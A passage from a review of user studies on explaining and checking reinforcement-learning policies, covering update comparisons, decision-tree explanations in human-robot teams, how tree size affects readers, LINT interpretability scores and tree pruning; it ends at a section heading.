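Developers often need to compare a new version of an agent with the old one, and separate summaries are poorly suited to this. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS rates as important, so their clips can look the same. If the clips show different situations, viewers can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situations.

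Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested side-by-side clips of an agent before and after an update, in the same situation. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls worth different numbers of points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections, and participants decided whether to accept it. The researchers told them beforehand that an update could make the agent worse.

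There were four groups. One got only a notice that the agent had changed, and the system accepted every update for them. The others saw the old and new versions on one of these boards:

- the board they had just given feedback on
- a random board
- the board where the two versions' scores differed most

The researchers counted a decision as right overall if it kept the version with the better average score on 18 boards. By this measure, people who saw the board with the largest difference did significantly better than every other group. The gap was widest when the update was harmful.

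| | Feedback board | Board with largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates: right about the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates: right overall | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 7 | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People accepted 58% of the harmful updates when they saw the feedback board again. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps, which resembles the affirmation bias in the first capture-the-flag experiment. But some of these people may have judged correctly from what they saw, because an update can improve the agent on the feedback board without improving it on average. In the group that only got a notice, 74% of updates improved the agent on the feedback board and 65% improved it on average. So at least nine of every 35 updates that did not improve the agent on average did improve it on that board.

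The p-values are probably too small. The researchers seem to have treated each person's several decisions as independent, because the test statistics are larger than they could be if each participant counted once. Even so, a difference of 31 percentage points between groups of 62 and 73 people is hard to attribute to chance.

Satisfaction was again a poor guide to which display worked. The two groups were about equally satisfied, and people who saw the feedback board gave higher ratings for how well the clips showed the effect of their corrections (5.06 against 4.55).

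A larger problem is that the system had to score both versions on many boards to find the one with the largest difference in score, and the average of those scores could have shown people which version was better. Without an agreed score, the system couldn't choose a board this way. It could instead look for boards where the two versions act differently, as *I Don't Think So* proposes, but those differences may not matter to the user.

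A clip from the board with the largest difference can also mislead. Suppose an update gains ten points on one board and loses one point on each of the other 17. The clip shows the ten-point gain, even though the average score falls by about 0.4 points.

### Teaching a robot's policy with wrong examples

People who watch clips usually want to know what the agent will do in other situations. Narayan's thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025, released online in 2026) tested whether people learn this better if they also see moves the robot would not make. The idea comes from mathematics teaching, where students who explain and correct a wrong solution tend to remember the method for longer.

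The 39 participants learned about two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered a package and had to weigh the length of its route against the cost of driving through mud. The other had to decide whether fetching a skateboard was worth the detour. Coloured shapes stood in for the mud and other features, so people had to infer from the robot's routes what each one cost. After each set of demonstrations, participants got a test on a new grid:

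- The 14 people in the control group drew the route they expected the robot to take.
- Another 13 did the same and explained their reasoning.
- The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one.

The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study. In one, the robot cuts through mud, as if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two extra moves. Everyone who drew a wrong route saw the correct one afterwards.

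Participants then predicted routes on further grids, and 30 of them returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct routes, either immediately (p = 0.528) or after the delay (p = 0.873). They also did not differ significantly in regret, the reward lost by following the participant's route instead of the robot's.

On average, the two groups that wrote explanations got more routes right on the later test than on the first, while the control group got fewer right. The difference was not significant (p = 0.590), although the abstract presents it as a finding that the methods improve retention. Regret fell most in the group that only explained its own routes, but five of that group's 13 members did not return, so the average may partly reflect who came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

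The written explanations suggest why some people predicted better than others. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about the cost of each feature, and they generally predicted better than the rest. Two mostly imitated earlier examples, and one participant wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". Imitation works only if the new grid resembles the old one. However, people who understood the robot better may just have had more to write about costs.

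In this experiment, the robot always took the best route according to its own reward function, so nobody had to judge whether its policy was faulty. The only errors were in the examples and in people's predictions.

### States that nobody has recorded

Narayan's participants had to work out a rule from clips before they could predict what the agent would do in a new situation, whereas a readable policy gives people the rule directly. If no fast car came up behind the highway car during the recordings, no clip could show the highway car pulling out in front of one, but someone reading its decision tree could still look up what it would do.

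Searching the recordings doesn't remove this limit. One ASQ-IT user asked for a difficult lane change to see whether the car would fail at it, and the researcher had to explain that the tool returns only clips that satisfy the query. When a search finds nothing, the agent may avoid that behaviour, or the recordings may contain no situation that would lead to it.

A clip shows both the situation and the outcome, whereas someone reading the tree has to think of the fast car themselves. But the clip doesn't establish the cause, and the ASQ-IT users suggested several different triggers after watching the same two failures.

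If the tree is extracted from a network, its action in an unrecorded state may differ from the network's. Someone with a simulator can check for a difference by placing a fast car behind the agent and recording what it does. The tree may help them think of that test, and the new clip shows whether the network has the same fault as the tree.

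## Catching an agent's mistakes while working with it

Unlike a reviewer with a simulator, who can study a tree for as long as they like, someone working alongside the agent has to read the tree while doing something else and bears the consequences of any mistake they miss. Experiments on this kind of work can measure whether people understand the agent better, whether they reject its errors more often, and whether the team does better.

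People can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. A passenger in the highway car might see from the tree that it is about to move left, and let it happen because they assume the move is right. Another might brake at every lane change, which stops all the dangerous ones but makes the journey much slower. Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, studied how decision-tree explanations affect transparency. Transparency concerns how well people understand a robot, and increasing it does not necessarily make them better at overruling the robot.

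### Directions from a car that is often wrong

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, measured how often people accepted wrong advice. (This is the 2024 study that Tambwekar and Gombolay cited, though the paper was posted online in April 2025.) Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a small city. At each intersection, the car suggested a direction and gave a reason, and the participant chose which way to go. Roadblocks left one best route, so a mistake meant a U-turn or a much longer drive. About 30% of the time, the car suggested the opposite of the best direction.

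The reason came as a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a feature map, which coloured parts of the view ahead like a saliency map. The researchers made all the explanations by hand.

They also told participants how to recognise bad advice. The advice was right if the reason given concerned obstacles or the shortest route, and wrong if it concerned something external, such as the weather, the radio or rush-hour traffic. Participants should then do the opposite. One sentence that gave bad advice recommended turning right because "clear skies could impair our cameras". On a feature map, a highlighted sky meant the advice was bad. In a tree, only the highlighted path counted, so a test about the weather on another branch didn't matter.

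Participants also had a mini-map that was correct even when the advice was wrong. But it showed only the car and its destination, not the roadblocks, so they couldn't use it to check whether the road that looked shortest was open.

### Text did better than feature maps

In the first experiment, 30 people completed nine drives, three with each format. They accepted significantly less wrong advice with text than with feature maps (p = 0.002), though the paper gives the rates only in a chart. It reports no significant difference between the tree and either of the other formats. The introduction's claim that text led to fewer mistakes than the "other modalities" is therefore broader than this result.

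The test statistic was only 12.23 out of a possible 60, so the best format must have varied considerably from person to person.

Some of the text's advantage may have come from memory. The experiment used only six sentences, and a few participants said it was easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule. Silva and colleagues used 47 sentences in their next experiment. They found no significantly different trends in a pilot with 12 people, but a pilot that small could easily have missed a change.

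People took significantly longer to decide with the tree than with either other format. They were also less likely to follow one mistake with another. This measure divides consecutive mistakes by all mistakes, so a lower value means the mistakes were more scattered, but not necessarily fewer. Silva and colleagues suggest that the tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong. The extra reading time may also have helped.

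The share of wrong advice that people accept is an incomplete measure, because someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often people rejected good advice with each format.

### Spotting bad advice and following it anyway

The researchers noticed that participants often recognised bad advice and still took it. Suppose the destination is just to the left, but a construction site blocks the way. The car suggests left and gives a reason about the weather. The participant knows that this reason means the advice is wrong, but turns left anyway because it looks obviously correct on the mini-map. Some participants hoped that "this time it will be right". The paper doesn't count these cases, but they show that a person can understand an explanation and still not reject the error, so a clearer format would not have helped these participants.

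The task was also easier than finding a fault in a real agent. Participants only had to check the car's reason against a rule they had already learned, and once they knew the advice was wrong, they knew what to do instead. A real car might give a plausible reason for a bad turn, such as a construction site that is no longer there. In this experiment, a reason like that always meant the advice was good, so participants never practiced doubting it.

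Every participant drove with explanations, so the experiment can't show whether any of the formats was better than no explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people, included a group without explanations. Silva and colleagues cite it as evidence that merely showing an explanation can lead people to trust advice blindly.

### Choosing a format for each driver

Another 60 people tested an assistant that chose the format at each intersection. It recorded how often each person made mistakes with each format, and how often they said they didn't want to see it again. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn. If it expected a correct turn, the assistant gave more weight to the person's preferences, and if it expected a mistake, it gave more weight to their past performance:

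```
chance of a format = λ × (chance based on preference)
                   + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)
```

Here λ is the network's confidence in its prediction if the predicted turn is correct, and one minus that confidence if the turn is a mistake. Suppose someone dislikes trees but does well with them, so the chance of a tree is 10% based on preference and 60% based on performance. If the network is 80% sure they will turn correctly, the chance of a tree is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If it is 80% sure they will make a mistake, the chance rises to 50%.

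Each participant used this balanced assistant and one alternative.

| Alternative | People | Wrong advice accepted with the balanced assistant | Steps beyond the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random format | 12 | Less (p = 0.033) | No significant difference |
| Based on preference only | 12 | Less (p = 0.018) | Fewer (p = 0.038) |
| Based on performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
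| Always text | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Adapting the format worked better than choosing it at random or by preference, but there is no sign that it was better than giving everyone text. Even the positive results are fragile, because a strict correction for four comparisons would require p < 0.0125. Silva and colleagues conclude that balanced personalisation will do no worse than the best single format in a new setting. This conclusion is too strong, because a comparison among 12 people could miss a large disadvantage.

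The assistant also needed access to the correct turn to count mistakes and to set the weight given to preferences. A car with that information could recommend the correct turn. The method would make more sense where the correct answer is available during training but not afterwards, a case the study didn't test.

### Building a house with a robot

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2021) describes two experiments on a different task, which measured understanding and team performance separately. In the building game Minecraft, a person and a robot had to finish a house made of 89 objects. The robot could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build.

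The robot used two hand-designed decision trees, each with a depth of two and four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action. People saw the trees with the active path highlighted, a short phrase giving only the trees' current outputs, or no explanation.

Forty-eight people watched the game with each type of explanation. Every two minutes, the screen went blank and they answered multiple-choice questions that measured their understanding. The explanations did not significantly affect whether people knew what was happening in the game. Both the phrase and the trees helped them understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next or in altered situations. Explanation type accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the prediction scores after removing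 differences between people.

To measure performance, Paleja and colleagues timed another 30 people as they built the house with the robot three times, once with each type of explanation. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their times when building alone fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices, so "expert" here means a fast Minecraft player, not someone who knows about AI.

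| | Short phrase | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No benefit, and slower than with the phrase |
| Experts | Slower than with no explanation (both types pooled) | Slower than with no explanation (both types pooled) |

The paper plots the differences in building time but doesn't state the times in its text, so we can't say how many minutes an explanation saved or added. For novices, explanation type accounted for about 30% of the variation in building time after removing differences between people, a substantial effect.

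The evidence that explanations slowed experts is weaker. The test has 33 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the researchers counted two builds from each of the 17 experts as 34 independent results. Because p was just below 0.05, the effect might well not be significant if each expert were counted once. The researchers also divided people into experts and novices after seeing their solo times, so another experiment is needed to confirm the difference between the groups.

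Still, another result suggests the same thing. Half of the participants saw both of the robot's trees or outputs, while the other half saw only those for its own actions. Experts in the second group were significantly faster than those in the first. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about it distracted them from the building task and gave them little useful information.

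The trees improved understanding in one group but did not speed up building in another. No one took both tests, because the researchers didn't want to interrupt the builders with questions. We don't know whether the novices failed to understand the trees while playing, or understood them but spent so long reading them that they built no faster.

People's ratings alone would not have revealed this problem. Novices and experts, taken together, rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed its trees than when it displayed nothing.

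The experiment also gave people no faults to catch, because the researchers had adjusted the robot in a pilot study to make it highly cooperative. Experts who ignored its trees did no worse as a result, but they might have done much worse if the robot had sometimes fetched the wrong material.

### Reading a partner's rules, or rewriting them

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people read the tree between games instead of during them. The 50 participants played a version of Overcooked, in which two cooks earn points by making and serving soup. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points. Each person played four rounds in each kitchen and aimed for the highest score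 in the last round.

There were five groups of ten. After each round:

- one group could edit the agent's tree
- one saw a new tree after the agent had retrained for up to five minutes
- one saw the agent's unchanging tree
- one had the same unchanging agent but didn't see its tree
- one had an agent controlled by a neural network, and saw no explanation

The trees came from reinforcement learning, and the researchers pruned them from 256 leaves to two in the first kitchen and three in the second. Each leaf gave probabilities for several actions, so even someone who read the tree perfectly couldn't always predict the agent's next action.

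The tree agents were much weaker than the network before anyone played with them. These are average team scores with the simulated partners used in training:

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with a barrier | 315 | 403 |
| Kitchen with optional cooperation | 171 | 295 |

In the second kitchen, a pair of simple scripted agents that shared ingredients scored 408, and a pair that worked separately scored 306.

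The human teams' scores appear only in charts, but the significance tests show their order. In the kitchen with a barrier, people working with the network had significantly higher best scores than every group working with a tree agent. In the other kitchen, they beat three of the four tree groups in the final round, but not the group that could edit the tree. No group scored close to the scripted pair's 408.

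The cleanest test of whether reading the policy helps compares people who saw the unchanging tree with people who had the same agent but didn't see the tree. Paleja and colleagues found no objective benefit from seeing it. People read the tree between rounds, so distraction can't explain this result. Ten people per group may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. People may also have worked out the two- or three-leaf policy just by playing with the agent, or understood the policy's weaknesses but been able to do little about them.

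Editing removed that last obstacle. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people who could edit the tree did significantly better in the last round than people who could only read it. The editing group also improved significantly over the four rounds, as did the group whose agent retrained itself. In the kitchen with a barrier, no group improved significantly. The editing group's average fell after the first round and then recovered, so some early edits may have made the agent worse.

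Of these experiments, this one comes closest to having people repair a faulty policy, but it doesn't establish that they found the faults by reading. The paper doesn't analyse which rules people changed or why. Someone may have noticed a missing test in the tree, or changed an action at random and kept the change because the score went up. People familiar with decision trees improved more in the kitchen with optional cooperation, which fits the idea that reading mattered. Ratings of the editor's usability varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28.

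A partner's failure can be obvious without a tree. When the researchers tried passing ingredients across the counter to a network-controlled agent from an earlier project, it stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored zero. When the human player adapted to the agent's habit of working separately, the team scored 40. But the player had no way to correct the rule behind the failure.

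### When reading is worth the time

Reading an explanation helps a team only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose a car's directions are wrong 30% of the time, and a tree raises the share of wrong directions that a driver rejects from 50% to 80%. If each wrong turn adds 20 seconds, the tree saves an average of 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8 seconds per intersection. A driver who needs five seconds to read it would finish sooner by ignoring it. If each wrong turn adds a minute, the tree saves 5.4 seconds, slightly more than the time needed to read it.

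The same calculation shows why people may stop reading explanations from a reliable agent. If only 1% of the advice is wrong, the tree saves less than a fifth of a second per intersection, even when a wrong turn adds a minute. Ignoring the tree is then reasonable on average, but nobody is checking when the agent does make a mistake. Average time saved is the wrong measure if that mistake could kill someone.

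In the navigation study, the clock stopped while people made up their minds, so the tree's slowness did not count against them. The results show how well people catch errors when reading doesn't use up their time. The Minecraft players had to read while the clock ran, but their robot made no planned errors. None of these experiments gave people the same faulty agent with and without time pressure, so they can't show how many more errors people miss when they are in a hurry.

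Some errors would happen too fast for a person to catch in time, whatever format the policy was in. When the highway car pulls out in front of a faster car, that car closes the gap in 1.5 seconds, so a passenger would have to know about the missing test before the journey started.

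## How tree size and program length affect the reader

The time a reader needs to find a missing test before the agent uses the policy depends partly on the policy's size. In a full binary tree of depth d, every path has d tests, and each extra level doubles the number of leaves. A reader can predict one action by following d tests, but has to judge 2^d leaves to check the whole policy.

| Depth | Tests to predict one action | Leaves to check |
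|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 7 | 128 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Increasing a tree's depth from 4 to 10 makes a prediction take 2.5 times as long to trace and the whole tree 64 times as long to audit. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge a leaf, the smaller tree takes eight minutes and the larger one takes eight and a half hours. In one hour, the reviewer could judge 120 of the larger tree's 1,024 leaves. If one leaf is faulty and the reviewer picks leaves at random, they have a 12% chance of reaching it.

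Prediction tasks barely show this difference. Someone who gets each test right 99% of the time will predict 96% of actions correctly with a tree of depth 4 and 90% with a tree of depth 10. An experimenter who measured only prediction might conclude that the larger tree is almost as easy to check.

Real trees are usually lopsided, so they have fewer leaves than the formula gives. The 385-leaf Pong tree would have 65,536 leaves if it were full to its depth of 16. A reviewer can also save time by spotting a bad test near the top, which affects every leaf below it.

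Judging each leaf separately may not be enough to find a failure. The toy Pong tree whose paddle oscillates has 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, and the oscillation must involve at least two of those leaves. Each might look sensible on its own. A reader who checked every sequence of two different leaves would have 240 to consider in this tree and over a million in a tree with 1,024 leaves, although many of these sequences can never happen.

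### More rules cost time

The main experiments on size used static models, which take one input and give one answer, such as whether to approve a loan. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A typical rule gives an alien dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

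In three kinds of task, participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a suggested one, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right. The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed only 367, mainly because others failed two sets of practice questions. The researchers estimated how much time each kind of complexity added to reaching a right answer.

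| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts had significant effects for both food and medicine, while repetition had no significant effect for either. The paper's text reports significant effects of lines and output items only for food, but the p-values in its table are much smaller for medicine, so the text probably swaps food and medicine.

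None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and suspect that people slowed down on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. In pilot tests, people under time pressure preferred to guess. A reviewer with a deadline might therefore make more mistakes on a longer policy.

There was also weak evidence that longer outputs reduced accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments, reports p = 0.011 for medicine and 0.077 for food, before a strict correction for dozens of tests. If these estimates are right, someone who answers 80% of questions correctly with two items in the output would answer about 73% correctly with five.

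People worked more slowly when a program gave a complicated condition a name than when its rules spelled out the condition each time. The researchers had expected these new concepts to make people faster. A program for the highway car, for example, might define "unsafe left" once, as "a car is beside us on the left or approaching fast", and then use the name in its rules. Each named concept in the experiment appeared in only two rules, so looking up its definition may have taken more time than the name saved. If a policy used "unsafe left" in 20 rules, the name would probably save time overall, because a reviewer would have to check the definition only once.

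Eight extra lines added only eight or nine seconds, probably because participants could scan for the words that applied to their alien and skip the rest. A reviewer checking a whole policy can't skip lines. Participants also couldn't have recognized a rule as wrong, because they had no prior knowledge of what, for example, a calm alien should eat. Lage and colleagues leave finding errors to future work.

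### Longer paths and more mistakes

Size can affect readers' accuracy when paths get long enough. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 930 people who each worked through a decision tree, a weighted sum and a tiny neural network. People calculated each model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then gave its answer for a slightly different input. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

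| Model | First input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Weighted sum | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Many people found even the tree hard to follow. If those who couldn't follow it guessed, only about 54% of participants worked out its first answer.

Slack and colleagues measured complexity by counting the operations a computer performs to get one answer. In their example tree, reaching a leaf takes 17 operations at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10. People took longer as the count rose, and with trees they also made more mistakes. The paper shows this trend in a chart without giving its size. They found no clear trend in accuracy for the weighted sums or networks.

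The difference from the alien experiments may come from the participants. Slack and colleagues kept everyone who passed a simple addition question and reported making a full effort, whereas Lage and colleagues kept only people who had shown they could do the task. Each test on a path is also another chance to take the wrong branch. Following a tree extracted from an agent involves the same steps, so this result should also apply to forward simulation. It provides little evidence about validation, because the operation count excludes branches the input doesn't reach.

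A different layout might help. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared formats for credit scoring. According to the review by Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them. A 1992 study by Subramanian and others found that people preferred trees to tables in games, so the best format may depend on the task.

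A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outcomes, which makes it easy to check that every combination has an outcome. But a full table with d yes-or-no conditions has 2^d combinations, so it grows as fast as a tree. It also can't list a condition that the policy never tests, so a table for the highway car would have no entry for a fast car behind it.

### Predicting a model better and correcting it less

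*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018 preprint, final version 2021) measured how well people predicted a model's output and how well they corrected its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as floor area. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's predictions. Every version predicted the same prices, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

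In the first experiment, 1,250 people each got one of these four versions or no model. After a training phase, people with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. When the model was badly wrong about the last two apartments, people who saw weights were less likely to correct it than people who didn't. This problem came from showing the weights, not from having fewer features. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting both the model's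 output and the apartment prices.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference in correction essentially disappeared. People who saw weights also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where they estimated each price before seeing the model.

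These results are a warning for readable policies, because the people best at forward simulation were in the groups that were worse at catching large errors. Someone tracing a highway state through a tree may be too busy comparing numbers with thresholds to notice how dangerous the situation is. But it is uncertain whether the results transfer to policies, because the participants were laypeople who were adjusting a price, not looking for faults, and the comparison rests on two unusual apartments.

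Both remedies would be easy to try with policies. A reviewer could decide what a sensible driver would do in a state before reading the tree's action, and software could mark states with unusual combinations of features. AAR/AI already includes the first step, but the control group's task in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues also included it, so we can't tell from their results whether it helped.

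### Measuring a program instead of a reader

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers often measure the policy itself. Kohler and colleagues converted trees, weighted sums and neural networks into plain Python programs with every calculation written out. They measured how long each program took to choose an action and its size in bytes. For a full tree, running time grows with depth, as does the work of predicting an action, while program size grows with the number of leaves, as does the work of auditing the tree.

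Running time and size can rank policies differently. Trees were easier than neural networks by running time, but some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. The conversion also affected the scores. When the researchers left the calculations hidden inside software libraries, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had.

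Neither measure captures everything a reader has to do. One of the paper's programs drives an underpowered car up a hill by calculating three values from its position x and speed v, and taking the action with the highest value:

```
action 0:   0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
action 1:  −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
action 2:  −0.763x +  8.237v + 0.054
```

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the three formulas give about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car takes action 2. The program is very short, and a reader can easily do this calculation with a calculator. But to validate the program, the reader has to work out which formula gives the largest value for every combination of position and speed, and the formulas don't show this directly.

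Size in bytes can be a misleading measure of readability, since replacing "s[0]" with "gap_ahead" makes a program longer but easier to understand. Running time can also mislead, because a computer multiplies two decimals almost as quickly as it compares them, while most people take much longer to multiply them.

Kohler and colleagues did not test any readers. They support their measures by showing that the results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than formulas and the difficulty of a tree varied with its size. This agreement is some evidence that the measures rank broad types of policy correctly, but it doesn't show that a tree with twice as many bytes is twice as hard to read, or that people miss more of its faults.

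### Asking language models to explain and rebuild a policy

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, an undated preprint, found that counting lines, loops or conditions did not reliably measure how interpretable a program was. They proposed the LINT score instead, which takes three language models:

1. An explainer reads the policy and describes its behaviour in everyday language.
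2. A verifier rejects the description if it uses programming jargon or gives line-by-line instructions.
3. A reconstructor writes a new program from the description alone.

The score compares how the two programs behave. One version is the share of states in which they choose the same action, calculated the same way as fidelity. The idea is that if a policy is easy to understand, one person should be able to describe it well enough for another to rebuild it.

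To check the score against people's responses, the researchers recruited 93 participants through two university computing departments. Each participant rated how interpretable several programs were and picked the video that matched each program's behaviour. Thirty-three of them read five programs for Karel, a simple robot that moves around a grid.

| Karel program | LINT | Average rating, out of 5 | Picked the right video |
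|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |

LINT separated the two programs that people found easiest from the other three, but it couldn't rank programs that were close in interpretability. People rated FourCorners significantly more interpretable than Seeder, while LINT scored both at almost zero. Bashir and colleagues say that a difference this small may not matter in practice.

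The scores near zero may also understate how well people can follow a program. More than half of the participants matched FourCorners and Seeder to the right video, although the language models almost completely failed to rebuild those programs. Seeder's figure may be inflated, because some participants said they could easily rule out the wrong videos. The researchers used GPT-4 for every step. A stronger model might rebuild all three programs, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to follow.

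LINT also correlated more strongly with people's ratings than with whether they chose the right video. The correlations were 0.447 and 0.204 for Karel, and 0.278 and 0.126 for the strategy game MicroRTS. All four were statistically significant, and much better than those from asking GPT-4 to rate the programs, which were close to zero or slightly negative.

The MicroRTS study comes closest to testing the effect of program length. Its 60 participants read two policies and versions of them padded with code that never changes the agent's behaviour.

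| MicroRTS policy | Rating: original | Padded | Right video: original | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3.90 | 3.40 | 56% | 49% |
| Policy 2 | 3.90 | 3.19 | 59% | 40% |

The fall in ratings was significant for both policies, but the fall in correct answers was not. Correct answers fell by 19 percentage points for the second policy, which would be serious if the effect were real, but 60 people answering one question about each program may be too few to establish it. The experiment lengthened the programs only with useless code, and a policy that is longer because it handles more situations may be harder to read for different reasons.

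Nobody in this study looked for faults, and LINT doesn't measure how visible they are. The small highway tree would probably get a high score, because a couple of sentences are enough to describe and rebuild it. The rebuilt tree would be missing the same test, whether or not either language model detected the omission.

### Cutting a thousand leaves to about thirty

If large policies are too long to check, one answer is to make them smaller. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), the researchers extracted trees of up to 1,024 leaves from trained networks and then removed branches step by step. They compared three methods, and the one that worked best in most environments uses the agent's own behaviour:

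1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep it if its reward is still high enough.
4. If it isn't, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

The method also merges neighbouring leaves that name the same action, which shortens the tree without changing what it does.

The lowest reward the method will accept depends on how well the previous tree did:

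```
lowest acceptable reward = min(max(previous − Δ, floor), original − Δ)
```

Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, Δ is 10 and the floor is 140. If the last tree earned 180, the next must earn at least 170. If the last tree earned 230 through luck, the next needs only 190, which is 10 below the original tree's reward, so a lucky run doesn't block further pruning. The reward can therefore fall from 200 to 140 through a series of small drops.

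The most detailed results are for a spacecraft-landing game in which the original network earned about 262 points.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree has about 3% of the original tree's leaves and earns 87% of its reward. This reward is just above the 200 points at which the game counts as solved. At 30 seconds a leaf, reading the smaller tree would take 16 minutes, compared with eight and a half hours for the original.

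This is an impressive reduction, but 32 leaves may be a lucky choice. The trees with 31 and 33 leaves both earned less, and rewards varied widely around each average (±91 for the 32-leaf tree). The best of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate, so the 32-leaf tree should be tested again before anyone relies on its average reward.

Pruning, the method's last step, cut the tree for balancing a pole on a cart from eight leaves to six without reducing its performance. In most environments, reward fell sharply once pruning passed a certain point. For two simulated robots, the extracted trees performed much worse than the networks even before pruning. The running robot's tree earned 5,023 points against its network's 8,898, and the walking robot's tree earned 1,815 against 3,917. Even 1,024 leaves were too few to copy those networks well.

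Pruning by visits and average reward is risky for a safety review. Suppose one branch of a highway tree makes the car wait for fast traffic behind it, and without that branch the car crashes once in 500 runs and loses 300 points each time. Removing the branch lowers the average reward by only 0.6 points, well within the allowed drop of 10. If the researchers test the smaller tree on 100 runs, there is an 82% chance that they won't see a crash. Ringer and Tokic check each removal because they recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for reward, but the check protects only branches whose removal lowers the average by more than the allowed drop.

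The method also accepts a smaller tree that earns enough reward, even if the tree chooses different actions from the network. So if the developer deploys the network, pruning may have removed the branch that would have shown the network's fault.

Ringer and Tokic did not test the pruned trees with people, and they call for user studies of which measures match human understanding. They also note that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its features are clearer. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, similarly warn that equating comprehensibility with simplicity can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

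### The experiment on size and faults

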